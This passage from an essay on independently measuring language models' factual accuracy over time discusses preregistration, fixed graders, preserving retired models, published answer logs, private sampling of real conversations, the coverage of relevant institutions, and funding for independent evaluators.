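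Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how much protection this kind of preregistration gives. In one task, models had to identify which peer reviews of scientific papers an AI had written. All the reviews dated from 2020, so people had presumably written every one. Some combinations of prompt and settings still led a model to label at least 3% of them as AI-written. A dishonest researcher could have picked such a combination and reported a discovery. In 73.9% of these cases, the same combination did not produce the false result with the next model released.

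Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment and waited for a new model. Of the seven combinations that had given a false result with the previous model, six failed with the new one. Their template has researchers state a precise rule for which future models qualify. A truthfulness series would need such a rule too, so that the evaluator couldn't skip an awkward release.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking claims about AI systems that do research, offers two further rules. First, every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives once it starts, even if it is never finished, so nobody gains by repeating a test until it succeeds. Second, an improvement counts only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches a minimum set beforehand. If the minimum is 1 percentage point and the error rate falls by 1.5 points, give or take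 0.8, the lower end is 0.7 and the improvement doesn't count.

Registration restrains only the people who register, so a company can still run twenty tests internally and publish the three that went well, unless a law or contract requires it to report the core measures every time.

### A grader that stays the same

The choice of grader can greatly affect the results. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then had five models look for these statements using a list of known falsehoods. He scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged statements that were actually false with the share of the falsehoods they found. The scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro.

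Using the same grader for years removes this source of change. Artificial Analysis does something similar in parts of its program. It still uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, and it always uses the same grader for one check in a test of office work. But OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4.1, so the evaluator should choose a grader with downloadable weights and store it with its prompt and software.

A frozen grader also becomes outdated. If the evaluator had chosen GPT-4o mini as its permanent grader in 2024, the grading would have been consistent but poor. The evaluator should run a second, current grader in every round, have people check samples of both graders' work, and regrade the saved answers when the old grader starts to miss too much.

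### Access to retired models

Saved answers don't help when the test has new questions, so the evaluator needs to rerun some old models whenever the questions or instructions change. Three models from each vendor could be used to link results from the old and new versions of the test.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible but doesn't give outsiders the right to run them. A comparison across vendors would need the same promise from OpenAI and Google. Companies can reasonably object to keeping every old model online, because this takes up computers and old models may lack current safeguards against misuse. They could instead switch retired versions on for approved evaluators for two weeks in each round of testing, which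 would cost less.

Even with the same weights, a model may not give the same answers when it is tested again. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models the same way and publishes their individual answers. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the new and old scores agreed on about 92% of questions, which is consistent with the randomness in how models choose words. On a reasoning test, HELM's official record for one model, Pythia, contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers and got some right.

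On a third test, Batzner and colleagues followed the same procedure, but the rerun used different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. An archive should therefore hold the questions themselves, the exact instructions, the software and a few hundred sample answers for checking that an old model still behaves as it used to. For a model that searches the web, it should also hold the pages the model found, because the same search may return different pages later.

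### Published answers and logs

Outsiders who have a model's individual answers can recalculate any measure, look for faulty questions and estimate each question's difficulty. Batzner and colleagues describe an archive from the EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who work on how to test AI, that gives evaluators a common format for recording these answers. Each record lists who ran the test, on which model, and with which settings and scoring rule, and an optional second file holds every prompt and answer. Contributors can add corrections to a record but can't overwrite it.

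An old dispute about Meta's LLaMA 65B shows why such records are useful. Two published scores for the model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference turned out to come from the software that ran the test. The archive lists both scores together with their origins. But contributors often don't know the settings or don't give them. In 98% of the entries, the service or computer system that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

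Publishing everything at once would reveal the private questions. The evaluator could instead publish the logs of each round's new questions when it retires them. For the anchors, it could publish a hash, a short code computed from the log file that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. Outsiders who eventually received the file could then confirm that it contained the original answers.

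### Real questions without exposing users

A question bank shows how models do on chosen questions. To learn how often people receive false answers, an outsider has to measure real conversations, which have to stay private. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model, comes close to what outsiders would need, but only OpenAI runs it, and the company hasn't used it for its main factual error rates.

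In an outside version, the evaluator could pick random numbers that determine which conversations enter the sample, so that the company can't choose them. Software on the company's computers would remove names and other identifying details. The old and new models would answer the same conversations there, and the evaluator's grader would mark the answers. A few people who have signed confidentiality agreements would check some of the grader's marks, and only the counts would leave the building.

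*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for safety audits, in which part of the audit team sees sensitive material on site. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without seeing it.

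The sample can still include only people who let the company use their conversations, and they may ask different questions from those who refuse. The evaluator also has to trust that the company has provided the complete pool of conversations. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them in an important way only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

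No single mix of questions represents all users. Suppose model A errs on 2% of everyday questions and 20% of specialist ones, and model B on 4% and 12%. Someone who asks 10% specialist questions gets fewer errors from A (3.8% against 4.8%), while someone who asks 40% gets fewer from B (7.2% against 9.2%). If evaluators publish error rates for each type of question, users can calculate the average for their own mix. Differences between users are also less of a problem for measuring a trend than for ranking models, because if a vendor's error rate falls for every type of question, it falls for every user whose mix stays the same.

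### Which institutions cover factual accuracy

Private companies and research groups already test the factual accuracy of language models, but the government bodies and the EU code that could supply parts of this system focus mainly on other subjects.

| Organization or rule | What it could contribute | Does it cover factual accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Government testers with access to leading models | Not among its listed subjects |
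| UK AI Security Institute | Inspect, free software for running tests | Not a main subject |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | A neutral host for private questions | Language tasks only planned |
| Epoch AI | Independent runs of public tests | Yes, with SimpleQA Verified |
| Artificial Analysis | Private questions for all vendors | Yes, with AA-Omniscience |
| HELM | Published individual answers | Yes, in some tests |
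| EvalEval coalition | A format and archive for results | Yes, if contributors submit such results |
| AVERI | A design for audits | Partly, where errors cause harm |
| Anthropic's promise to preserve weights | Old models | Only by making later tests possible |
| EU Code of Practice | Reports to a regulator | Not among its named risks |

CAISI's capability tests cover software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and its national security tests cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). CAISI's recent history suggests that relying on one government office for a long series of results is risky. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable ones.

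The US center for AI safety's news page includes assessments of Chinese models released as late as August. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The US government's newer tests wouldn't help either. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had not released the text a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The executive order behind these tests provides for a classified assessment of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

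Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must report to the EU's AI Office on four kinds of serious risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include ordinary false answers. Signatories must also keep technical documentation for ten years, which would help outsiders reconstruct an old test if they could obtain the documentation, but the code doesn't require companies to keep the old model available.

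Calls for outside testing increased in autumn 2026. Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was now broad agreement on independent auditors with access to AI companies' systems. The auditors would verify safety and report to regulators and academics, among others. A law written along these lines could easily leave out factual errors, since lawmakers would probably think first of hacking and biological weapons. Adding the core measures to the reports would take companies little extra work, because they already count factual errors for their own purposes.

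There is a case for leaving factual accuracy out. Regulators have few experts, a wrong date does less damage than a cyberattack, and customers can switch to a more accurate chatbot. But customers need to know the error rates to tell which chatbot is more accurate. Brundage and colleagues also say auditors should cover errors that harm users, such as false medical information. A compromise would be to require error rates for health, law and finance first.

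### Independence and funding

Evaluators need access to the models and money to pay their staff, and AI companies can supply both. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they have chosen. It proposes a new body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant access to private information can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether it is published.

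Their remedies include disclosure of all financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A truthfulness series would also need a rule giving the evaluator the right to publish every registered result, including the bad ones, without the vendor's approval.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The institute has raised $7.5 million, more than three times the estimated cost of the question bank and its ten rounds. Some of the money came from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. AVERI takes no cash from the developers of leading models but does accept free use of the models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles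 Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). This makes AVERI less dependent on the developers than a salary would, but a company could still withdraw free use after an unwelcome result.

Public money removes commercial pressure but can bring political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, which has been renamed, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about their independence. For the cyber assessments, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for income rather than on AI companies.

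To spread the risk, each large vendor could pay a fixed annual fee into a shared fund, with governments and foundations adding the rest. A board without vendor members would choose the evaluator for several years at a time. No vendor could then cut the evaluator's income after a poor result. The question bank and its rounds would cost about $440,000 a year, so the fees would be small. Two or three universities could hold copies of the questions, logs and grader so that another team could continue the series if the first lost its funding.
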